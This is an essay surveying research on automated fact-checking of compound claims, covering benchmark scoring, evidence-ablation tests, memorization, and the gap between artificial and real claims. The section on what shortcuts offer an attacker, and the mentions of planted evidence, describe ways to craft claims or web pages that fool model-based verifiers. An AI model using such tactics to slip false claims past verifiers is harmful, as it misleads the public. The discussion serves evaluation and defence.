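A remembered fact may be correct, but a reader can't check it against a source, and it may be out of date. It can also override the evidence. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models multi-hop problems in which the prompt changed some facts. The models often ignored the changes and used only what they had learned in training. Further training on such problems could fail to fix this and often damaged the models' stored knowledge.

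### Does a refutation need every document?

The main objection to the HoVer score is that it requires too much evidence for refutations, since a verifier can stop searching once it finds the evidence against one part of a conjunction.

HoVer has a claim of this kind, that "Reason Is Treason" is a single by a British band from outside England and that the band behind the album *Novelty* isn't from England either. The gold evidence comes from four pages. Two are enough to refute the claim, because the single's page identifies the band as Kasabian and Kasabian's page shows that it formed in Leicester, England. The other two only confirm the true part, that *Novelty* is by a band from outside England, the American band Jawbox. A verifier that found only the first two pages and answered "not supported" would score no point, even though those pages fully justify its answer.

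A fairer score would set a different requirement for each label, as these simplified versions of the claim show.

| Claim | Label | Evidence a fair score would require |
|---|---|---|
| "Reason Is Treason" is by an English band and *Novelty* is by an American one. | supported | all four pages |
| "Reason Is Treason" is by a Scottish band and *Novelty* is by an American one. | refuted | the pages on the single and Kasabian |
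| "Reason Is Treason" is by a Scottish band and *Novelty* is by a Welsh one. | refuted | the pages on the single and Kasabian, or those on the album and Jawbox |
| "Reason Is Treason" is by an English band and *Novelty* is by a band that hated touring. | not enough information | all four pages, with nothing on Jawbox's about touring |

Evidence that refutes one part of a claim has to include any page that identifies what that part is about. Kasabian's page alone isn't enough, because the claim doesn't name the band. For a "not enough information" verdict, no page can prove that the evidence is missing, but the verifier should at least have checked the pages where it would most likely appear.

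FEVER's scoring comes close to this for refutations, since a verifier needs only one of the complete evidence sets that annotators recorded. HoVer's data doesn't allow it, because each claim has a single list of documents and "not supported" covers two labels.

The objection explains only some of the system's missing evidence. Half of the claims in the development set are supported and need evidence for every part. Even if the system judged all the other claims correctly, they would account for only 50 of its 73.7 points. The remaining 23.7 points would have to come from supported claims, but at most 14.5% of all claims had both the right verdict and evidence from every document. So the system must have correctly answered "supported" without evidence from every document on at least 9.2% of claims, or about 370. The true number is probably much higher, because the system probably made some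 mistakes on the other half.

### Removing the evidence

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on the evidence by deleting some of it. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained three models, including BERT, on HoVer and chose claims that all three judged correctly. They then deleted one sentence from each claim's gold evidence and asked annotators whether the rest was still sufficient.

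In 200 of the cases the researchers examined, all three models kept their verdict after a sentence was deleted from the evidence. Annotators found the remaining evidence insufficient in 156 of these. In the other 44, the deleted sentence was irrelevant or repeated something in the remaining text, so even gold evidence can include more than a claim needs. The researchers selected equal numbers of cases in which the models kept, changed or disagreed on the verdict, so the result doesn't show how often models keep their verdict when a sentence is missing.

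Adding examples with deleted evidence to the training data raised BERT's score for recognising insufficient evidence on HoVer from 58 to 75. Its score on ordinary HoVer claims, where the evidence is complete, also rose slightly, from 80.8 to 81.9.

The deleted evidence has to leave a realistic gap. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* found a weakness in training on placeholder text, and the same weakness appeared on FEVER. There, a simple word-counting model scored 1.000 on new placeholders but 0.000 when the evidence was a real sentence on a similar subject that didn't settle the claim.

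Language models can cite their own evidence, so they can be tested without gold labels. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences they based it on, deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. All the claims were originally labelled supported or refuted, so a model that relies on the evidence should answer "not enough information" once it is gone, and its accuracy against those labels should fall to zero. The table gives the results on FEVER.

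| Model | Accuracy at the start | Share of accuracy kept after one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard training on FEVER | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the accuracy that remains after deletion mainly to memory. After the first round, some of that accuracy may be legitimate, because a page can state the same fact twice and the models didn't always cite every relevant sentence. That explanation is weaker after four rounds.

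Another likely cause of the 89% for standard training is that the researchers left out all FEVER claims labelled "not enough information", so this version of Llama was never trained to abstain. Their own method, REAL, presents each training claim twice, once with its evidence and the correct label, and once without the evidence and labelled "not enough information". REAL therefore trains the model on almost exactly the task used in the test.

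REAL's abstentions also transferred to three other datasets, but they lowered accuracy on one of them, a set of claims about climate change (74.9%, compared with 84.5% after standard training). REAL deletes all the known evidence for a claim at once, so a model could learn to abstain when nothing relevant is left and still accept a four-hop claim with one document missing. This wouldn't show up in the scores, because FEVER has few multi-hop claims and even the study's "strict" accuracy requires only one gold sentence.

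### Changing a fact or checking the steps

Deleting a document shows whether a verifier needs it, but not whether the verifier connects it to the others. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) defines "disconnected reasoning" as reaching an answer without using one fact to select and interpret another. To detect this, researchers withhold each of two facts in turn and combine the model's outputs by a simple rule. If the combination gives the full answer, the model could have reached that answer without connecting the facts.

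A verifier might reach the right verdict on incomplete evidence for a FEVER claim that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. The album's page identifies the band as Pink Floyd, and the band's page gives 1965 as the year it formed. A verifier given only the band's page might compare that date with the claim's 1967 and answer "refuted", although nothing on that page links the band to the album.

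Researchers can also test a verifier by changing a fact in its evidence. If they change 1965 to 1967 on Pink Floyd's page, the verdict should change to "supported". If they replace the band's name on the album's page and supply no page on the new band, the verdict should change to "not enough information". A verifier that relies on memorized facts about Pink Floyd may answer "refuted" every time.

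A test of how much a model depends on evidence needs a prompt that rules out outside knowledge. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a language model to fabricate evidence against the correct label, but its prompt for judging claims with evidence includes an instruction to use both the evidence and the model's own knowledge. A model that sticks to a correct verdict is therefore following its instructions, and it would also be harder to fool with a planted web page.

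A third approach is to check the reasoning as well as the verdict. Kwon and colleagues added a model that accepts a reasoning step only if it connects to the earlier steps and states a single relation that the supplied passages support. When the answering model checked its own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%.

ReflectFact, a method from Zhao and colleagues, checks during reasoning whether the model is relying on memory. The model answers each sub-question twice, with and without the evidence. If the answers match, both may have come from memory, so the model must answer again and quote its source. Removing this check lowered the verdict score by 0.6 to 1.2 points on HoVer and by about 2.5 points on EX-FEVER. These figures may understate the check's value, because the score doesn't rise when the model adds a quotation to a verdict it had already got right from memory.

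### What shortcuts offer an attacker

Test accuracy is a poor guide to how a verifier will perform against someone who chooses claims on which its shortcuts fail. The false item in the list of film credits is easy to spot, but another HoVer alteration changes only "appeared in" to "starred in", and the result reads as naturally as the original. A model's memory may help little with events after its training, and GPT-4.1's low multilingual score suggests that memory is less reliable in some other languages.

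An attacker can also put the false part where the search is likely to miss the evidence. A careful verifier would then abstain, but one that accepts partial evidence may answer "supported". Small exaggerations are a particular risk. When Atanasova and colleagues deleted adverbs and similar modifiers that a claim depended on from the evidence, models recognised that the evidence was insufficient only 21% of the time, compared with 63% for dates. A verifier may therefore accept that someone "heavily revised" a screenplay when the source says only that he revised it.

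Anyone running a verifier can look for this weakness without gold evidence by removing the cited documents one at a time and asking for a new verdict, which takes one extra call per document. If a "supported" verdict never changes, the documents may repeat one another, or the verdict may not depend on them.

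## Do the test claims resemble real misinformation?

A verifier's difficulty with compound claims matters in practice only if people make such claims. FEVER and HoVer can't show whether they do, because annotators wrote the claims in both datasets from Wikipedia. Collections of fact-checked claims and rumours are better evidence.

### A test claim next to a political claim

The table compares one of HoVer's four-hop claims with a Facebook post from January 2021 that PolitiFact examined. The post is an example in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, which presents ClaimDecomp, a dataset of 1,200 PolitiFact claims broken into yes-or-no questions.

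| | HoVer claim | Facebook post |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | The car model that Trevor Bayne drives came out for 2006, and the 1997 CART rookie of the year drives it in NASCAR. | Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock worth $1.25 million one day before Joe Biden ordered that all federal vehicles be electric. |
| Who would say it | Hardly anyone, since most people would name the car and the driver | Someone who wants readers to distrust Pelosi |
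| What makes it hard | It hides two names, Ford Fusion and Patrick Carpentier. | It hides an accusation, that she traded on inside information. |
| What settles it | Four Wikipedia pages that state the facts | Her reported transactions, Biden's order, and a judgement on whether the purchases were improper |

Length doesn't distinguish the two kinds of claim, since ClaimDecomp's claims average about 33 tokens, barely more than HoVer's four-hop claims.

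The annotators wrote three questions about the post. Two follow from its wording: whether Pelosi bought that much stock the day before the order, and whether the order covered all federal vehicles. PolitiFact's summary of its reasons doesn't answer either, so the annotators answered "unknown" to both. The third is whether the purchases were improper insider trading, and the answer is "no". A verifier that applied Kleene's rule to the first two answers would leave the claim undecided. It could refute the accusation only if it recognised that the post accuses Pelosi of insider trading.

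Real claims can also leave out names. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, note that claims taken from fact-checking articles often lack context or contain unresolved references. A post may use "he" or "this bill" because its first readers knew who or what was meant. A verifier needs the surrounding conversation to work out the reference, whereas a HoVer claim contains enough clues to find the missing name in Wikipedia.

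HoVer's claims also contain only text, whereas Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of online claims combine text with images or other media.

### How common are compound claims?

Akhter and colleagues looked for compound claims in three collections by counting verbs and sentences. ClaimDecomp had used a similar filter on PolitiFact claims.

| Collection | Claims before filtering | Claims kept | Share kept | Average parts per kept claim |
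|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME (Twitter rumours) | 1,972 | 423 | 21% | 2.9 |
| MMM-Fact (a subset with 6 to 10 sources per claim) | 21,873 | 1,181 | 5% | 2.0 |
| COVID-Fact | 4,086 | 163 | 4% | 2.7 |
| PolitiFact (for ClaimDecomp) | 6,859 | 1,494 | 22% | about 2.2 |

The PHEME average covers the 399 claims that also had usable evidence. The ClaimDecomp average comes from a sample of the final dataset and counts only questions that follow from a claim's wording.

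Akhter and colleagues call their filter a proxy. They removed claims with "fewer than three verbs and two sentences", which leaves it unclear whether a claim had to meet both conditions to stay. They credit the method to ClaimDecomp, but ClaimDecomp required at least four verbs and didn't count sentences. It also removed claims whose fact-check had no summary of reasons, so part of the reduction is unrelated to complexity.

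Counting verbs can underestimate or overestimate how many parts a claim has. "Holt won the prize in 1980, 1984 and 1990" has one verb but three parts. The Columbia team's claim that Janet Leigh "was from New York and was an author" is a plain conjunction, but it has too few verbs for either filter. "Police say they believe the gunman has fled" has at least three verbs, but a fact-checker would probably want to check only whether the gunman has fled. In MMM-Fact, the kept claims average slightly under two parts (2,326 parts from 1,181 claims), so some must have only one.

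The gap between 21% and 5% may be partly due to how the collections record claims. PHEME keeps the text of the tweet, which can run to several sentences, whereas fact-checking datasets often reduce a claim to a single sentence. AVeriTeC is even less useful for measuring how common compound claims are, because its annotators split them where they could.

Roughly a fifth of political claims and Twitter rumours therefore seem to be clearly compound. The share with at least two parts is probably higher, because short conjunctions with two verbs seem more common than single facts stated with three or four. A reliable figure would require people to count the parts in a random sample, and even that would describe only the claims that fact-checkers or researchers had chosen to collect.

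### How much evidence does a political claim need?

In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) measured a claim's complexity by its evidence instead of its wording. Their dataset, PolitiHop, has 500 claims with the PolitiFact article on each. Annotators marked sets of sentences in the article that were sufficient to reach the verdict. One sentence was enough for only 24.8% of the claims, compared with 83.2% in FEVER.

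These figures aren't directly comparable. FEVER's evidence is encyclopedia text that wasn't written to assess the claim, while a PolitiFact article already argues about whether the claim is true. Ostrowski and colleagues also told annotators to choose sentences that sum up the whole article, which favours longer sets. A hop in PolitiHop is a step in a journalist's explanation, so a verifier doesn't have to find a separate document for it.

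One PolitiHop claim is that 20 million Chinese people converted to Islam after proof that the coronavirus doesn't affect Muslims. The fact-checker points out that the video offered as evidence was already online in 2019, before the first reports of the outbreak, and that Muslims can catch the disease, as the outbreak in Iran showed. This discredits the claim's source and its premise, as in many of the cases that Glockner and colleagues examined, without addressing how many people converted. HoVer has no refutations like this, because its evidence directly addresses the facts in the claim.

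ClaimDecomp shows that checking a claim can require answering questions that its wording doesn't raise. It divides the questions for 100 claims into literal ones, which anyone could ask after reading the claim, and implied ones, which require further knowledge. On average, each claim had 2.15 literal and 1.02 implied questions. ClaimDecomp also groups the implied questions by the knowledge needed to ask them.

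| Knowledge needed | Share of implied questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 38.8% | Did Obama's election cause the stock market to fall? |
| Background to the claim | 37.6% | Does voting by mail carry a greater risk of fraud? |
| What the speaker is hinting at | 16.5% | Was Pelosi's purchase insider trading? |
| Sound use of statistics | 7.1% | Does the country with the most gun deaths also have the highest rate? |

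A language model trained to write literal and implied questions from the claim alone produced 74% of the literal ones but only 18% of the implied ones. With PolitiFact's summary of its reasons, it produced 95% and 50%. The test covered only 50 claims, and newer models may do better than the one it used, Google's T5 from 2019. But the result suggests a circular problem, because a verifier needs some of the evidence to determine what to search for.

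### Does practice on artificial claims carry over?

Ostrowski and colleagues tested this by training Transformer-XH, a model that can pass information between sentences, on FEVER and then on political claims. They also used LIAR-PLUS, a larger set of PolitiFact claims with summaries but no marked evidence. In the table, the joint score is the share of cases with both the right verdict and a complete set of evidence.

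| Training before PolitiHop | Development verdict F1 | Development joint score | Test verdict F1 | Test joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 34.8 | 43.3 | 23.5 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 64.6 | 38.3 | 57.3 | 24.5 |
| FEVER, then LIAR-PLUS | 48.6 | 32.6 | 59.9 | 21.5 |

Adding FEVER made every development score worse. On the 200 test claims, it led to five more correct verdicts but six fewer correct verdicts with complete evidence. These results come from a single training run, and differences of five or six claims could easily be chance. Other PolitiFact claims helped much more, at least with the verdicts on test claims.

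Ostrowski and colleagues suggest that FEVER's language is too different from PolitiHop's. On a measure of vocabulary difference from PolitiHop, FEVER scored 0.278 and LIAR-PLUS scored 0.063. But FEVER's claims are also mostly simple, so a better test would add HoVer's training claims instead and compare the results over several runs. The earlier finding that a HoVer-trained verifier failed on EX-FEVER's explanations, even though both datasets are artificial, isn't encouraging.

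Being able to connect sentences also gave Transformer-XH no clear advantage on political claims. It did about as well as BERT, which read each sentence separately, even though it had clearly beaten similar models on FEVER and HotpotQA. Allowing it anywhere from one to seven hops made no consistent difference.

A remedy can also work on real claims even if it fails on artificial ones. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which web search improved a language model's verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER, so a developer who tested the method only on FEVER would have rejected it.

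### What AVeriTeC scores measure

AVeriTeC is the main benchmark of real claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had checked and tried to exclude evidence published after each claim. In competitions based on AVeriTeC, a system's verdict counts only if the evidence submitted with it is close enough to what the annotators found.

The winning score fell from 63% in the first competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, to 33.17% in the next one, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025). This doesn't mean that verifiers got worse, because the second competition allowed only openly available models that ran on one graphics card and took at most a minute per claim. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the second competition also replaced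 an evidence measure based on matching words with one in which a language model judges how much of the reference evidence a system found.

The new measure reversed much of the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists both scores for five systems on the same claims. The winner scored 0.33 on the new measure and 0.41 on the old one. The system with the lowest new score, 0.20, had the highest old score, 0.49. So how the organisers compare evidence can heavily affect the apparent difference between two verifiers on real claims.

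Systems score higher when only their verdicts are graded. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that InFact, the winner of the first competition, labelled 72.4% of the 500 development claims correctly. GPT-4o labelled 53.2% correctly without any evidence. These figures and the competition scores combine compound and simple claims, so they can't show how much difficulty the compound ones cause.

Pavlíček and colleagues came closer to separating the causes of failure by varying how much text the same verifier had to search. It reached 65.0% accuracy on AVeriTeC claims when it searched only the annotators' evidence. Searching the full collections instead lowered its accuracy by 17 to 29 points across FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC.

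The 2026 competition that Cao and colleagues describe used claims with images. The best system scored 0.5455, and the organisers' own scored 0.1136. A verdict counted only if the system found more than 30% of the reference evidence. Test claims had an average of about three question-and-answer pairs as evidence, and for a claim with exactly three, finding one would be enough. A verifier could therefore get credit for a compound claim after finding evidence on only one part. HoVer's score is much stricter because it requires evidence from every document.

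### Every part true, and the whole misleading

Suppose a flood closed a town's library in March, and in June the mayor cut the library's budget. Someone then writes, "The mayor cut the library's budget, and the library closed." The claim has two parts:

- The mayor cut the library's budget. The council's minutes support this.
- The library closed. A newspaper report supports this.

The claim passes the every-part standard because evidence supports each part. But most readers will infer that the cut came first and caused the closure, and both inferences are false. Splitting the claim more carefully doesn't help, because the sentence never states a cause.

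Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that verifiers that translate claims into logic have a basic limit. Such verifiers treat a claim as supported if it follows logically from verified facts, even if its wording misleads people. In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", but people often hear it as "A, and then B" or "A, and so B". In the paper's example, a man fights with his partner and decides to leave her. Describing the events in that order is misleading if he had decided before the fight.

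The word "or" can mislead too. If the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it logically follows that tariffs will rise for France or some other European countries. Readers would think the other countries might face a rise, though no evidence suggests this. People also often hear "if" as "only if". If the evidence shows that French tariffs will rise in any case, a verifier can accept the claim "If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will go up." Readers may then conclude that lower interest rates would prevent the rise.

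To fix this, Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, and checking those inferences too. For the library claim, the list should include the order of events and the cause. The claim's score would be the share of inferences that pass, so a claim with enough harmless true inferences would still score well despite the false ones.

This position paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often people draw these inferences from real claims or how well a model would predict them. Chan and colleagues also see a danger in simply adding a second test to the logical one, because people reasonably draw many conclusions that don't strictly follow. From "the central bank may raise rates", most people would conclude that it may also leave them unchanged, and a stricter verifier could reject that harmless statement.

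In their review of formal methods, Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a limit on what these methods can deliver. They agree that a claim can follow from the evidence and still mislead, and that professional fact-checkers are expected to catch such claims. They add that splitting a claim can preserve its truth without preserving what it implies. But they think the objection is weaker for claims about arithmetic, and cite VeriFin's checks of company accounts.

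That exception suits VeriFin's questions, which ask for a defined figure, but it fits political statistics less well because they are often correct and still misleading. ClaimDecomp includes a statement by Joe Biden whose figures were all correct but came from different periods and weren't directly comparable. PolitiFact rated it half true, while a verifier that checked only the individual figures would have accepted it.

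The two papers disagree less about logic than it may appear. A solver could refute "the budget cut caused the closure" if someone wrote that down as a condition to check. The hard part is first working out what the claim implies. A language model that reads the whole claim also has to work this out, and it will accept the library claim if it checks only the literal wording.

AVeriTeC offers some evidence on how systems handle such claims, because its label for conflicting evidence also covers claims that mislead by leaving out context. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports an F1 near zero on this label for every version of the system. The team also trained a separate model to recognise these claims, but it failed to learn the task, perhaps because fewer than 7% of the training claims had the label. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the second competition scored above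 0.1 on this label or on "not enough evidence". Since the label also covers sources that disagree, these scores don't isolate misleading claims. The image dataset is no more useful, because only about seven of its 352 test claims (2.0%) have the label.

### What artificial claims are good for

Artificial claims let researchers change one thing at a time. HoVer's writers could replace a driver's name with a description and leave most of the claim unchanged. Liu and colleagues could put an error in a less prominent part of a claim. Someone studying Facebook posts cannot choose the errors, and a post with more parts may also be longer, more political or harder to find evidence for.

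The labels and evidence are also easier to control. PolitiHop's annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences counted as evidence (0.437, where 1 is perfect agreement). Ostrowski and colleagues dropped the label for insufficient evidence because it was rare and the annotators often disagreed about it. Real collections can also be very lopsided. In the image dataset, 95.3% of the training claims are refuted, so a model can do well in training by rejecting every claim.

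Results on real claims can also depend on factors unrelated to reasoning. Cao and colleagues report that some web pages supplied to competitors had no usable text, because of login walls or because the collection program had saved only menus and cookie notices. The winning team collected the pages again with better software and gained 24.4% more text for checking the written part of the test claims, so its score reflects this work as well as the quality of its verdicts.

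Artificial tests are therefore better than real claims for finding the cause of a failure, but worse for showing how often it matters. HoVer can show that a verifier fails to track unnamed people, but not how many false posts exploit this or whether the verifier would detect the accusation against Pelosi.

### Do propagandists write for the verifier?

The attacks came from competitors in FEVER 2.0 and from researchers in later studies. Chan and colleagues argue that language models could learn to produce compound claims that pass a logical check and still mislead readers, but this is a prediction, and they cite no case of it. Kekatos and colleagues mention that planted evidence can manipulate verifiers, but planting evidence targets the search rather than the wording of a claim.

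The misleading claims in PolitiFact's files are weak evidence that people deliberately try to fool automated verifiers. The post about Pelosi combines a real disclosure with a false insinuation, which is a good way to persuade people whether or not a program checks the post, so its author may never have thought about verifiers. Stronger evidence would be a record of someone submitting several versions of a false claim to a verifier and publishing the one it accepted.
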